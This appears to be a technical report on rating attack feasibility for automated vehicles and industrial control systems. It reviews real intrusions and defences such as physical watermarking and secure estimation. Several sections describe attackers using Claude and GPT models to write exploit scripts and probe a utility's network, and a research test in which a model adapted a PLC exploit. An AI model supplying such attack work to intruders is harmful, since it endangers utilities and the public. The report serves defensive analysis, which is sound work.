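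| Knowledge of the item | Public 0, restricted 3, confidential 7, strictly confidential 11 |
| Window of opportunity | Unlimited 0, easy 1, moderate 4, difficult 10 |
| Equipment | Standard 0, specialised 4, bespoke 7, several bespoke items 9 |

Elapsed time includes finding the weakness, developing the attack and carrying it out. Knowledge means the information about the design that the attacker needs. The window of opportunity combines the type of access with how long it lasts. Equipment is bespoke if it must be specially built, or if it is very expensive or hard to obtain.

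A total of 0–13 points means high feasibility, 14–19 medium, 20–24 low and 25 or more very low. If the steps of an attack need different levels of skill, *Security Engineering for ISO 21434* (2020) rates the whole attack at the highest level, so an attack with one expert step and one proficient step counts as expert.

The jump from 4 to 17 points for elapsed time can decide the feasibility rating by itself. Suppose the other four factors add up to 8. An attack that takes a month then totals 12 points, which is high feasibility, while one that takes six months totals 25, which is very low.

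Published versions of the scale also differ here. An attack that takes five months gets 17 points in Breier and Hou's table, 10 in *Security Risk Analysis Methodologies for Automotive Systems* (2023) and 4 in Röttgermann, Blossey and Schülting's *A pragmatic Approach to apply HEAVENS Threat-Level for Attack Feasibility Determination* (2025). Two companies could therefore agree on every fact about an attack and still rate it differently, so an assessment should state which version of the scale it used.

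### Rating by distance alone

The simplest of the three methods uses only the attack vector, which describes how remote the attacker can be. The rating is high for an attack over a wide network, medium for one from an adjacent network, low for one that needs local access and very low for one that needs physical access. An analyst can apply this method in seconds, before anyone has designed the details. But the rating stays the same however well the system behind the entry point is protected.

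The third method borrows a formula from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), a general scheme for software flaws:

E = 8.22 × V × C × P × U

V stands for the attack vector, C for the attack's complexity, P for the privileges it needs and U for whether a user has to do something. For a physical attack, V is 0.20 and the other three multiply to at most 0.556, so E is at most 0.91. Since every value up to 1.05 counts as very low, this method, like the vector method, rates every physical attack very low.

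Breier and Hou show that the vector method can underrate an attack, using the example of a gateway computer with an open debug port, a connector that engineers use during development. Anyone who buys a spare gateway can read out a diagnostic secret that all vehicles of that type share. The vector method gives this attack a risk value of 1, but the attack-potential method gives it 3 points, which means high feasibility and a risk value of 4.

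### Two ways to stop a taxi

Suppose two attackers both want the driverless taxi to stop in a traffic lane and stay there, which would be a major operational harm. One takes over a remote-assistance worker's account and sends false guidance. The other stands at a junction and blinds the cameras with a strong lamp. No manufacturer publishes its own points, so those below are plausible judgements about a composite vehicle.

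| | Cloud account | Lamp at the roadside |
|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Up to a month: 4 | Up to a week: 1 |
| Expertise | Expert: 6 | Proficient: 3 |
| Knowledge | How the car handles guidance, confidential: 7 | Public: 0 |
| Window | Until staff notice the login, moderate: 4 | While a taxi passes, moderate: 4 |
| Equipment | Standard: 0 | Specialised: 4 |
| Total | 21 | 12 |
| Attack-potential rating | Low, risk 2 | High, risk 4 |
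| Vector rating | Network: high, risk 4 | Adjacent: medium, risk 3 |

The two methods rank the attacks in opposite orders. The vector method ranks the cloud account attack first because the attacker can be anywhere, while the attack-potential method ranks the lamp attack first because it takes little effort.

The lamp doesn't fit the vector categories well. "Adjacent" is a reasonable choice because the attacker has to be nearby, but another analyst might choose "Physical", which would cut the risk value from 3 to 1. Breier and Hou say that sensor spoofing needs its own interpretation of feasibility.

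The vector method also can't distinguish the lamp from a much harder roadside attack, because both have the same vector. Creating a fake car with lidar pulses might require six months (17), an expert (6), public knowledge (0), a difficult window of opportunity (10) and bespoke equipment (7), for a total of 40, which is far into the very low band.

*Securing Cloud-Assisted Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* also ranks sensor attacks above cloud attacks, using DREAD, which averages scores for damage, reproducibility, exploitability, affected users and discoverability. Camera attacks score 4.8 out of 5, lidar attacks 4.6 and threats to cloud interfaces between 3 and 3.8. Lidar spoofing needs precise timing, so it is hard to see why lidar attacks score almost as high as camera attacks.

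A leaked document or a weak password could raise the cloud attack's low rating. If a document explaining the guidance messages leaked, the knowledge points would fall from 7 to 0 and the feasibility would rise to medium. If the service had an unchanged default password, like the one behind the break-in at two manufacturers in early 2026, a proficient attacker might need only a day and no secret knowledge. The window of opportunity would still score 4 points, so the total would be 7 and the feasibility would be high.

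Neither method considers how many vehicles an attack affects. A lamp stops the taxis at one junction, while a remote-assistance account might reach taxis all over a city. In Breier and Hou's experience, companies commonly reduce risks rated 3 or higher, so an operator using the attack-potential method, which rates the cloud attack at 2, could leave that risk untreated. Listing "the whole fleet stops" as a separate damage scenario with severe impact would raise the risk to 3, even if the feasibility stayed low.

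### Finding the attacks to rate

Analysts can rate only the attacks they have thought of. STRIDE, a checklist from Microsoft, helps them look for six kinds of threat: spoofing an identity, tampering with data, repudiation (denying an action), information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege. They go through the components and connections in a design and ask which of the six could happen at each. In the taxi example, the stolen account is spoofing and the lamp is denial of service.

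Czekster (2025), in *Showcasing standards and approaches for cybersecurity, safety, and privacy issues*, recommends using STRIDE early in development to identify what could go wrong. STRIDE doesn't show how an attacker would carry out an attack or how the car would move afterwards. Its "Tampering" category, for example, covers both a changed radio setting and a changed steering gain.

An attack tree shows the routes an attacker could take to a goal, such as stopping a taxi in traffic. The goal goes at the top, and the branches below it show either alternative routes or steps that the attacker has to complete together, such as stealing a login and learning how the car handles guidance. *Automating Function-Level TARA for Automotive Full-Lifecycle Security* (2025) scores each attack step in such a tree on the five factors and works upwards from the bottom. The tree helps in choosing defences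 because a single protection may block several branches.

Analysts can draw on CAPEC, a catalogue of more than 500 attack patterns that the US non-profit MITRE maintains, for the branches of an attack tree. Most entries give a typical severity, the skill required and the steps involved. In October 2026 Marques and colleagues combined CAPEC with STRIDE in one database. An analyst first picks a STRIDE category, then looks up the matching attack patterns and uses their steps to build the tree.

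They tried this on the headlamp, using the database to find a spoofing attack that weakens Bluetooth encryption while two devices agree on a key, and a denial-of-service attack that overloads the Bluetooth software. The spoofing attack got a risk value of 3, compared with 4 in the standard's example. The denial-of-service attack got 2, the same as in the example.

Marques and colleagues suggest that the 3 may be more realistic, but their scoring wrongly treats an attack as more feasible if it requires more skill. They give 1, 3 or 5 points for an attack's likelihood and 1, 3 or 5 for the skill it requires, then add the two and count a higher total as more feasible. If low skill earned 5 points instead of 1, the overload attack would rise from 2 to 3, and neither result would match the standard's example.

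CAPEC's ratings also describe a typical computer system, while the feasibility of an attack depends on the particular car. CAPEC is therefore more useful for finding attacks than for scoring them.

### Would another analyst give the same score?

Breier and Hou rate one attack under different assumptions about who carries it out, changing nothing else. The attacker uses an electromagnetic pulse to make a control unit skip the check on a software update. In every case the attack needs an expert (scored 6), public knowledge (0) and specialised equipment (4).

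| Attacker | Time | Window | Total | Feasibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First to develop the attack, on their own unit | 17 | 0 | 27 | Very low |
| Repeats a known attack on their own unit | 1 | 0 | 11 | High |
| Repeats it in a workshop | 1 | 4 | 15 | Medium |
| Repeats it on a stranger's car | 1 | 10 | 21 | Low |

The car's design is the same in all four rows, but the risk value for a major impact ranges from 1 to 4. Two analysts could therefore reach opposite decisions without either making a mistake.

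Breier and Hou propose to settle this with fixed rules. Analysts would assume that the attacker is repeating a known attack, assume the widest access available to any attacker who could cause the damage, and count a chip's resistance only once someone supplies evidence of it. These rules should bring ratings closer together but would also lead to some unnecessary testing. Breier and Hou haven't yet measured whether independent teams that follow the rules agree.

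Breier and Hou cite a similar complaint from industry by Greiner and colleagues, who report that the attack-potential method gives inconsistent results and that analysts interpret the window of opportunity very differently. In *WOLVES*, Kamtam, Lu and colleagues instead estimate the window by simulation. This gives the same answer each time, but someone still has to choose the simulation's assumptions.

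The best figures on agreement between raters come from outside the car industry. In *Beyond the Mandate* (2026), eight people rated threats to AI agents that make payments, and 111 of their 120 ratings fell in the same severity band as the original rater's. Agreement was strong, but the questionnaire specified the threats and the system design, and the participants had practised on two examples. A vehicle analyst also has to find the attack path and decide who the attacker is, and Breier and Hou's four ratings diverge at those steps.

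In *Towards a More Systematic Approach to Secure Systems Design and Analysis* (2013), 39 experts in seven groups ranked ways to attack a system. Individuals differed, and some groups agreed much more than others. Pooling the answers made them more consistent. It is an easy precaution, but it doesn't guarantee that the ranking is correct.

Röttgermann and colleagues measured a different kind of agreement by comparing the attack-potential method with HEAVENS, an automotive scheme that leaves out elapsed time, on all 256 combinations of the other four factors. The ratings matched in 189 cases, and HEAVENS rated the attack as more feasible in 55 and less feasible in 12. But the researchers gave both methods the same inputs and calculated the elapsed time for the attack-potential method from the other four factors. The comparison therefore tests the two formulas, and the researchers expect experts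 to choose different inputs.

### Effort and probability

Engineers can use past failures to estimate how often a brake hose will burst. Past attacks are a less reliable guide, because attackers adapt and look for whatever the defender has neglected. A method that nobody used last year may be common next year. Critics conclude that an attack has no stable probability and that any risk value based on one means little.

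Defenders of scoring reply that the attack-potential method ranks attacks by the effort they need and doesn't forecast anything. An analyst can estimate that effort without guessing what anyone will do. This is a good answer for the five factors, since none of them measures whether anybody wants to carry out the attack.

In practice, feasibility and likelihood get confused. *Security Risk Analysis Methodologies for Automotive Systems* defines attack potential as effort, then treats a low score as a higher likelihood of success. *Security Engineering for ISO 21434* calls feasibility "likelihood" in its risk matrix. A low score suggests that an attempt would succeed, but it doesn't indicate how many attempts to expect. The numbers are also only ranks, so a risk of 4 isn't twice a risk of 2, and adding risk values is meaningless.

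Some methods include motive. The University of Michigan's Mcity Threat Identification Model, an early attempt to rate threats to automated vehicles, considers the attacker's skill and motivation, the vulnerable component, the method and the consequences (Carney, 2018, *Threat identification tool for cybersecurity in self-driving cars*). Its highest likelihood rating for automated parking, 6 out of 10, went to two attacks. In one, a mechanic disables the range sensors to create more repair work. In the other, an expert sends a false signal that switches off remote parking.

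*Adapting Threat Modeling Methods for the Automotive Industry* (Karahasanovic, Kleberger and Almgren, 2017) starts from the attackers. It adapts Intel's Threat Agent Risk Assessment (also abbreviated to TARA) and describes 19 types of attacker, including car thieves and hacktivists, by their motives, skills and resources.

The lamp costs the same everywhere and the attack's feasibility score is the same in every city, but motive varies. Someone is more likely to use the lamp in London, where some taxi drivers have talked of blinding robotaxis' sensors, so an operator could reasonably protect its London cars first. But motives can change within weeks, for example after a strike or a fatal accident, so they are a poor basis for design decisions that have to last 15 years.

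The effort an attack requires also changes, usually downwards. Once someone publishes an attack, the next attacker can skip months of work, and an AI model may supply some of the expertise they lack. Breier and Hou would therefore reassess a rating whenever the design or the range of likely attackers changes, or when someone publishes an attack on a similar component.

A repair can also make a rating out of date, because attackers move to the next easiest path. In the gateway example, after the debug port is locked, an attacker can still get the shared secret by disturbing the chip's voltage or measuring its power use. Both attacks score 8 points, so the feasibility stays high and the risk value stays at 4. Breier and Hou propose replacing the shared secret with a public key that only verifies certificates, so that there is no secret in the gateway to steal by any of the three attacks.

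## Who has attacked industrial systems, and what AI tools have changed

A feasibility rating depends heavily on the attacker the analyst has in mind. Plant operators can check that assumption against real cases, because a small number of attackers have damaged or shut down industrial processes and investigators have reconstructed how they did it. These cases also help operators judge how much of an attacker's work an AI model could now do.

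### Four usual attackers

| Profile | Knowledge | Access | Money | Patience | Goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insider | One plant, in detail | Has it already, or had it until recently | Little | Weeks or months | Revenge or profit |
| Criminal | Office networks, rarely the process | Stolen or bought passwords, unpatched servers | Enough to buy tools | Days or weeks, then moves on | Ransom |
| Activist | Usually little | Devices that anyone can find on the internet | Little | Short | Publicity |
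| State group | Can hire process engineers | Several routes, including suppliers | Ample | Months or years | Spying, sabotage, preparing for war |

The profiles are only tendencies. A state group may get in with the same default password that an activist would try, and may pose as an activist afterwards. Criminals can also stop a process without accessing its controllers. In 2021 Colonial Pipeline, which carries fuel to the US East Coast, shut its pipeline for several days after a ransomware gang attacked its office computers.

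### Attacks from 2000 to 2017

In early 2000, Vitek Boden sent radio commands from his car to sewage pumps in Maroochy Shire, Australia, causing repeated failures with no apparent explanation. He had worked for the contractor that installed the controls, and the council had since turned him down for a job. His laptop identified itself on the network as one of the pumping stations. He interfered with pumps or alarms at least 46 times, and about 800,000 litres of raw sewage ran into parks, creeks and a hotel's grounds.

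Stuxnet, malware that researchers discovered in 2010, attacked centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant in Natanz. The plant's controllers had no internet connection, so the malware travelled on USB drives. It tampered only with Siemens controllers connected to particular makes of motor drive running at centrifuge speeds. At Natanz it ran the centrifuges too fast and then far too slowly, while replaying normal readings to hide the change. Outside analysts linked it to the loss of about 1,000 centrifuges. Most researchers attribute it to the United States and Israel, though neither government has confirmed this.

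On 23 December 2015, attackers cut the power to about 225,000 customers of three Ukrainian electricity companies. They had got in months earlier through infected email attachments, then stolen remote-access passwords and studied how the operators worked. On the day, they opened circuit breakers from the operators' own screens and disabled the devices that linked the control rooms to the substations, so staff had to drive out and close the breakers by hand. Power returned within about six hours. A year later, attackers cut power to part of Kyiv for about an hour, using malware that could send commands to breakers directly. US prosecutors have since charged six Russian military intelligence officers over these and other attacks.

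The Triton attackers targeted the safety instrumented system of a Saudi petrochemical plant in 2017. They reached the workstation that engineers used to program the safety controllers, and one controller's key switch was in a position that allowed program changes. Their code contained a mistake, and the controllers detected a fault and shut the plant down. Nobody was hurt. Disabling the safety system would have done no damage until something else went wrong in the plant, so the attackers would probably also have had to attack the process itself.

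### A heat and power plant in Poland

On 29 December 2025, in freezing weather, attackers struck more than 30 Polish wind and solar farms, a manufacturer and two plants that supply heat and electricity. CERT Polska (2026), one of Poland's national computer emergency teams, spent over three months investigating the smaller plant, which heats the homes of about 50,000 people.

CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* traces the attack to a wind farm. The attacker got into the wind farm's firewall over the internet, and from there into a mobile router that connected the site to the electricity distributor's private network. The plant had a controller on the same network that still had its default administrator password. Because the network let any connected device contact any other, the attacker could log in to this controller and use it to reach the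 rest of the plant.

The attacker explored the plant's network for about a week, including on a Sunday and Christmas Day. On the morning of the attack, they switched Siemens PLCs to stop mode and locked them with a password. A steam turbine and the water treatment system shut down. Operators began recovery work while the attacker was still in the network, and restored the controllers from backups. No customer lost heat or power.

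The plant's staff first blamed contractors who were doing maintenance that day. CERT Polska suspected an attack only because it knew about the other attacks. Similar incidents may therefore be missing from the public record, particularly at plants where a stopped controller could plausibly have a harmless cause.

CERT Polska's *Energy Sector Incident Report* found default passwords on many of the devices the attacker damaged at the wind and solar farms. The distributors lost remote control of the farms, but the turbines and panels kept generating power. Losing the output of all 30 sites would not have destabilised the national grid.

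Investigators disagree about which group was responsible. CERT Polska found that the attacker's servers and routers overlapped with those of Static Tundra, a group that The Hacker News (2026) links to Russia's Federal Security Service. The security companies ESET and Dragos attributed the attack, with moderate confidence, to a different group. The dispute makes little difference to a plant's threat model, because both groups are well funded and patient. Nobody had publicly tied Static Tundra to destructive attacks before, so a group's history of spying is weak evidence that it won't turn to sabotage.

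### Knowing the process and finding a way in

| Attack | Steps that needed knowledge of the process | Steps that needed only access or general computer skills |
|---|---|---|
| Maroochy, 2000 | Choosing pumps and alarms whose failure would cause a spill | Sending commands to a radio network that accepted them from anyone with the right equipment |
| Stuxnet, 2010 | Choosing speeds that damage a centrifuge; imitating normal readings | Spreading between Windows computers |
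| Ukraine, 2015 | Choosing which breakers to open, with the help of the operators' screens | Stealing passwords; disabling communication devices |
| Triton, 2017 | Working out how the safety system protected the plant, which a damaging attack would have required | Reaching the engineering workstation |
| Poland, 2025 | Almost none | Using weak logins; stopping and locking controllers |

Triton also required detailed knowledge of one model of safety controller. An attacker can get this product knowledge anywhere by buying the same model and taking it apart. Knowledge of a plant's process is harder to get from outside, because two plants can use identical controllers for different jobs. The number that sets a boiler's pressure in one may set a conveyor's speed in the other.

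An attacker who only wants to stop a process usually does not need to understand it, because a stop command works the same way whatever the controller is running. Making a machine damage itself is much harder, because the attacker has to know which values are dangerous, which protective devices will respond and how long the operators will take to notice.

The harm a stop causes depends on the plant. A steam turbine normally stops safely, as one did in Poland. A sewage pump that stops while sewage keeps arriving will eventually cause a spill, so an attacker with no engineering knowledge could stop one and do much the same damage as Boden did.

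### The warning about Siemens controllers

On 19 August 2026 the NSA, the FBI and three other US agencies issued advisory AA26-231A, *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs*. It concerns a family of controllers common in factories, power plants and waterworks, including models that run safety functions. The agencies reported that unidentified attackers were:

- searching internet scanning services for exposed controllers
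- using AI to write scripts that exploit published weaknesses, and disguising them as ordinary monitoring tools
- logging in to devices with default or minimal password protection
- reading and writing data in the controllers' memory.

The agencies judged that the attackers were probably exploring their targets and testing their tools to prepare for later disruption. They warned that unauthorised access could stop production, damage equipment or interfere with emergency shutdowns, but they reported no spill, injury or damaged machine from this campaign. SecurityWeek's *Hackers Using AI to Target Siemens PLCs in Critical US Sectors* likewise reported that the advisory described no high-impact attack.

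The lack of damage is only partly reassuring, because an attacker who can write to a controller's memory already has a disruption resource and may only need to learn which value to change. The advisory's main text doesn't explain how the agencies recognised the scripts as AI-generated, so outsiders can't judge how much of the work the AI did.

Other attacks that summer did affect operations. CBS News' *U.S. investigating whether Iran was behind cyberattack on Minnesota water systems* (2026) reported that they affected more than 30 community water systems in Minnesota. Investigators thought Iranian hackers were probably responsible and saw no sign that any water had become unsafe to drink, according to SEJ's *US Sees Iran Likely Behind Cyberattack on 30+ Minnesota Water Systems* (2026). The attacks eventually reached utilities in at least 12 states.

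Accounts of the damage differ. SecurityWeek reported no confirmed disruption to water supplies. About two weeks later, Cybersecurity Dive reported that attackers had changed passwords and left operators unable to monitor their systems, and that some utilities briefly suspended water service or had sewage floods. The later report may reflect newer information, and a sewage flood isn't a supply disruption. None of these reports connects the water attacks to AI-written scripts, so the floods are evidence of what attackers can do through exposed controllers, with or without AI.

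### An AI model and a real controller

On 1 September 2026 the security company Forescout published a test of whether AI could help attack a controller directly. Its researchers already had a working attack on one controller from the German manufacturer WAGO and wanted to adapt it to a similar model, so that they could run their own code on the device without a password. They gave the AI the existing attack, a copy of the second controller's software and a network connection to a real unit.

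The researchers began with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, which found a way to crash the controller but failed to take control of it and spent a lot of time on false leads. They then switched to the stronger Claude Opus 4.6, pointed it to the part of the software that contained the flaw, helped it analyse sections of code and steered it away from dead ends. With this help, the model worked out why the earlier attempts had failed.

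The adapted attack worked, and within another 12 minutes the model produced two harmless demonstrations in which the controller sent network messages on command. The researchers then asked the model to plan a tool for controlling the device remotely over a longer period. While testing code for the tool, the model overwrote part of the controller's permanent memory and destroyed the device.

Forescout put the cost of the last stage of the successful attack at $535.74, for a session of 8 hours and 32 minutes spread over several days. These figures leave out the earlier sessions, the researchers' wages and the original attack, so they greatly understate what an attacker starting from nothing would need. Forescout accepts that the same researcher might have done the job faster and more cheaply without AI, and might have kept the controller working.

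Still, the result is a clear change from the previous year. Enterprise Security Tech's *AI Can't Hack It—Yet* (2025) reports that the same laboratory tested more than 50 models and concluded that AI-led hacking was not a current threat. The 2026 test also didn't use the strongest models of its time, which Forescout identifies as Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber. Those models would probably have needed less help from Forescout's researchers.

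The test ended at the controller, which had no pump or turbine attached, and the researchers didn't have to break into a network to reach it. Forescout had earlier used the original attack in a scenario where an attacker overrides the safety system of a movable bridge, and says that work required substantial expertise. Nobody has shown that an AI model directed by an unskilled person could do the same.

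### An intruder who didn't know what a gateway was for

A real intrusion gives better evidence about attackers who know little about industrial plants. In January 2026, someone broke into the office network of a water and drainage utility serving the Monterrey area of Mexico, as part of a larger campaign against government bodies. Dragos' *AI in the Breach* examines more than 350 files from the intrusion. Most were malicious scripts that AI had written, including one of 17,000 lines.

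The attacker used Claude to explore the network and OpenAI's GPT models to sort the stolen data. Dragos saw no sign that the attacker knew much about industrial systems or had set out to attack one. Claude found a server that linked the office network to the utility's control equipment, identified its purpose and classed it as a valuable target. Claude read the manufacturer's documentation and compiled a list of likely passwords. None of them worked, and Dragos found no evidence that the attacker reached the control systems.

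The AI replaced some expertise, because a person without industrial training might have overlooked the server. But an ordinary password that wasn't on the list was enough to stop this attempt. The attacker at the Polish plant got in, where the password was still the factory default.

CERT Polska concluded that a language model had probably also written most of a script that destroyed files at the Polish manufacturer. The script overwrote only part of each file, apparently to save time, but did it so inefficiently that overwriting whole files would have been faster. The poor code made little difference to the attack because the attacker already controlled the company's network.

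### Rescoring the Polish attack

The attack-potential method can show how much difference AI makes to an attack like the one on the Polish plant. The method's point system was designed for vehicles, and the values below are plausible judgements that did not come from CERT Polska. The right-hand column assumes that AI cuts the work from a month to a week and lets a proficient attacker do what would otherwise require an expert.

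| Factor | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Up to a month: 4 | Up to a week: 1 |
| Expertise | Expert: 6 | Proficient: 3 |
| Knowledge | How the sites connect, restricted: 3 | The same: 3 |
| Window | Until someone notices the logins, moderate: 4 | The same: 4 |
| Equipment | Standard: 0 | The same: 0 |
| Total | 17 | 11 |
| Feasibility | Medium | High |

If the knowledge were scored as public because the attacker found the connections by exploring, the scores would be 14 and 8, which are in the same two bands. For a severe impact, the risk value would rise from 4 to 5 in the vehicle standard's example matrix.

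Better network separation would have mattered more than the attacker's tools. If the private network had kept its devices apart, the attacker would have needed confidential knowledge (7) and had a difficult window of opportunity (10). The attack would then have scored 21, or low feasibility, even with AI.

AI makes less practical difference to the rating for Triton. Reasonable scores for the attack would be 19 for time, 8 for several experts, 7 for confidential knowledge, 4 for a moderate window of opportunity and 4 for specialised equipment, a total of 42. If AI allowed one proficient person to do the work in a month, the total would fall to 22, which still means low feasibility. If that person took two months, the total would be 35, which means very low feasibility.

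On this scale, AI mainly lowers the points for time and expertise. If the points for knowledge, opportunity and equipment alone add up to 25 or more, the attack stays in the very low band however good the AI becomes. If they add up to 13 or less, a good enough AI can bring the attack into the high band. Operators can use these thresholds to find the ratings that most need another look.

### Can unskilled attackers now do this?

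The US agencies say AI is "dramatically reducing the technical expertise and time required" to develop working attack scripts. Greig (2026), in *NSA, FBI warns of hackers using AI-generated tools in attacks*, quotes Brian Proctor, who runs a company that tests industrial security, as saying "the barrier that used to be expertise is now time". Proctor sells protection against such attacks, but the Mexican case and Forescout's test both support a milder version of the claim, that AI can write tools quickly, adapt them to a target and explain unfamiliar equipment.

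The easiest attacks never required much expertise. Anyone who finds a controller on the internet with its default password can log in, and needs little help from AI. The hardest attacks still require a way into a well-protected plant and someone who understands the industrial process it runs. AI therefore probably matters most for attacks in between, where the attacker can reach a controller with a known flaw but couldn't previously have written the code to exploit it. With AI, one person could also attempt many more of these attacks at once.

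The need for process knowledge protects plants less than it seems to, because attackers can steal some of that knowledge in documents. The attackers in Poland stole emails and files about control systems from the organisations they broke into. A language model can read thousands of such files in the time an engineer needs for a few, and explain what each pump does. But documents can't show how the real plant responds to a change, which can depend on valves that stick and settings that operators have altered without recording them. An attacker who wants to cause a particular kind of damage still has to test the attack somewhere or risk failing.

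Testing an attack on the target is risky, as Forescout's destroyed controller shows. An attacker who hoped to stay hidden for months would have lost access and probably alerted the operators. But an activist who only wanted to stop the plant would have succeeded. Attackers' lack of skill therefore protects a plant much better against precise sabotage than against a shutdown.

So an operator shouldn't leave unskilled attackers out of a threat model just because they couldn't repeat Stuxnet. A waterworks with an exposed sewage-pump controller should assume that such attackers can now cause a spill. At a chemical plant that shuts down safely and keeps its safety system on a separate network, causing an explosion is still more likely to require an insider or a state group, but other attackers may be able to stop production for a few days.

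## How the threat model decides the defence

Every defence depends on an assumption about the attacker, and an attacker who doesn't fit it can get past even a well-built defence. A waterworks that expects attackers to stop its pumps needs staff who can run them by hand. If it expects attackers to falsify the tank level readings, those staff also need another way to check the levels, or they will make the wrong adjustments.

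| Defence | Assumption | Attacker it stops | Attacker it doesn't stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Message authentication | Only honest senders hold valid keys | Taxi passenger who plugs in a device and forges brake messages | Someone who spoofs a sensor, which then signs the false reading |
| Network separation | The operator has found and closed every route between the networks | Intruder in the office network | Technician whose infected laptop connects directly to the controllers |
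| Residual alarm | Damage requires a large gap between readings and predictions | Someone who suddenly shifts a reading by a metre | Someone who shifts it slowly, as in the lane drift |
| Secret signal added to commands | The attacker can't find out the current signal | Someone who replays old readings | Someone who reads the current commands and can predict the plant's response |
| Redundant sensors | The attacker can falsify fewer than half of them | Someone who spoofs one of three | Someone who makes two of three report the same false value |
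| Runtime safety limits | Dangerous commands fall outside the limits, which the attacker can't change | Someone who commands full steering lock at speed | Someone who steers gently into the next lane |
| Safe stop or manual control | The car or plant notices the attack, and the fallback state is safe | Someone who crashes the main computer | Someone who wants the taxi to stop |

How well authentication works also depends on key length and how often the controller checks. Authentication can't help when a corrupted AI agent signs its own bad gains.

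Networks are hard to keep completely separate. In a survey by SANS (2025), which sells cybersecurity training, unauthorised external access accounted for half of all incidents in industrial control systems. Suppliers often have their own connections to a plant, and SANS warns that these can expose the plant long before its owner realises it. The IT Nerd (2026), in *New report urges stronger OT security as AI-powered attacks threaten critical infrastructure*, quotes the security consultant John Strand as saying that operators can't isolate some old systems "without creating serious operational problems". A plant with such systems should assume that the attacker can reach its control network, and rely more on the defences further down the table.

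### A secret signal that exposes replay

A replay attack works because recorded readings look normal. The defender can detect old recordings by adding a small random signal to the commands and checking whether the readings respond to it. Liu, Mo and colleagues (2019) call this signal a physical watermark in *An Online Approach to Physical Watermark Design*.

A tank with one level sensor shows how this works. The level changes by

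y(k+1) = y(k) + u(k) + w(k) + n(k)

where u(k) is the ordinary pump command, which the controller calculates from the current reading, w(k) is the secret signal and n(k) is random noise. The monitor knows w(k), so it can subtract the signal's effect. In normal operation, the residual is just the noise:

r(k+1) = y(k+1) − y(k) − u(k) − w(k) = n(k)

During a replay, the readings contain the response to an old signal w′(k), but the monitor subtracts the current one. The residual becomes

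r(k+1) = n′(k) + w′(k) − w(k)

where n′(k) is the noise in the recording. If the noise has variance σ² and the signal has variance σ_w², the residual's variance rises from σ² to σ² + 2σ_w². Without a secret signal, it would stay at σ² and the replay would be invisible.

The signal also disturbs the real tank. The table shows by how much for a controller that adjusts the pump in proportion to the level error. The last column gives the number of readings a monitor needs to keep both false alarms and missed attacks at about 1%.

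| Size of the secret signal | Residual variance during replay | Variance of the true level | Readings needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Unchanged | Unchanged | Never detects it |
| Half the noise | 1.5 times normal | 1.25 times normal | About 265 |
| Equal to the noise | 3 times normal | 2 times normal | About 37 |

At one reading a second, the weaker signal would take more than four minutes to expose the replay. The attacker in the four-tank experiment drew water for only 80 seconds, so in a plant with these numbers only the stronger signal would raise an alarm in time.

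Several designs try to reduce the loss of control performance that the watermark signal causes. *Co-Design of Watermarking and Robust Control for Security in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2022) calculates the controller and the signal together, whereas earlier work added the signal to a finished controller. Liu and colleagues' method learns the plant's behaviour while it runs and adjusts the signal to match. *Delay-Induced Watermarking for Detection of Replay Attacks in Linear Systems* (2024) replaces the independent noise with a randomly varying, delayed copy of the state estimate. In its example, detection and control performance were comparable to or better than the usual method's.

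Lucia and colleagues keep the controller's choices secret instead of adding noise. At each step, the controller picks at random from several control rules, all of which keep the plant safe. An attacker who knows every rule still doesn't know which one the controller picked, so can't predict exactly which readings the detector will accept. Lucia and colleagues conclude that this makes perfect stealth impossible. But the range of readings the attacker predicts can still overlap the range the detector accepts, and a false reading in the overlap would raise no alarm. The overlap may be large if the rules produce similar commands or the plant is noisy.

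A secret signal added to the commands also fails against an attacker who can read the commands as they reach the plant and has an accurate model of the plant. The attacker can work out how the plant would respond to the signal and add that response to the false readings. The signal also can't expose a constant error added to live readings, because those readings still respond to the current signal.

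### How many false sensors a system can tolerate

In *Secure estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks* (2012; final version 2014), Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi worked out when a controller can recover a system's true state despite false readings from some sensors. A system is observable if its sensor readings over time are enough to determine its state. If an attacker can falsify up to s sensors, the state is recoverable only if the system stays observable after any 2s sensors are removed.

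The number is 2s rather than s because the readings don't show which sensors are false. Suppose two possible states, a and b, would produce different readings on only 2s sensors. An attacker can make half of those sensors report what they would in state b when the true state is a, or make the other half report what they would in state a when the true state is b. The controller receives the same data in both cases, so no calculation can tell the two states apart.

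In symbols, let z be the difference between two states and let supp(v) be the set of sensors for which the vector v isn't zero. After T readings, the controller can correct s false sensors if and only if, for every nonzero z,

|supp(Cz) ∪ supp(CAz) ∪ … ∪ supp(CAᵀ⁻¹z)| > 2s

The superscript T − 1 is a power, and the vertical bars denote the number of sensors in the combined set. The condition requires any difference between two states to eventually show on more than 2s sensors.

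Fawzi and colleagues assume only that the attacker controls the same s sensors throughout, and the false values can have any size or pattern. Their basic result leaves out noise. *Secure Estimation for Unmanned Aerial Vehicles against Adversarial Cyber Attacks* (2016) extends the method to drones and lets the set of attacked sensors change from step to step.

A controller can never correct for false readings from half or more of its sensors. Fawzi and colleagues prove that almost all systems reach the maximum below that limit, which is one false sensor out of three or two out of five. However, "almost all" refers to matrices with arbitrary entries, and real machines have more structure, so they can be exceptions. For example, a car might have three sensors, one each for distance from the lane centre, heading and turning rate. The heading and turning-rate sensors show how the distance changes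 but not its starting value, so the controller can't correct for a false distance sensor, even if the other two are sound.

Finding the false sensors can also take a lot of computing. The best method looks for the smallest set of false sensors that would explain all the readings. This is easy with three sensors, but there are about 17 trillion ways to choose 10 false sensors out of 100. Fawzi and colleagues therefore propose an approximation that can be computed efficiently. It minimises the total size of the disagreements instead of the number of sensors that disagree, but it may tolerate fewer false sensors.

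### Two sensors that agree on a false position

Suppose a car is 0.3 m to the left of the lane centre and has three sensors that each report its distance from the centre. In the table, distances to the left are positive.

| Case | Sensor 1 | Sensor 2 | Sensor 3 | Calculated position | True position |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.3 m | 0.3 m | 0.3 m | 0.3 m | 0.3 m |
| One falsified | 0.3 m | 0.3 m | −0.7 m | 0.3 m | 0.3 m |
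| Two falsified in the same way | 0.3 m | −0.7 m | −0.7 m | −0.7 m | 0.3 m |

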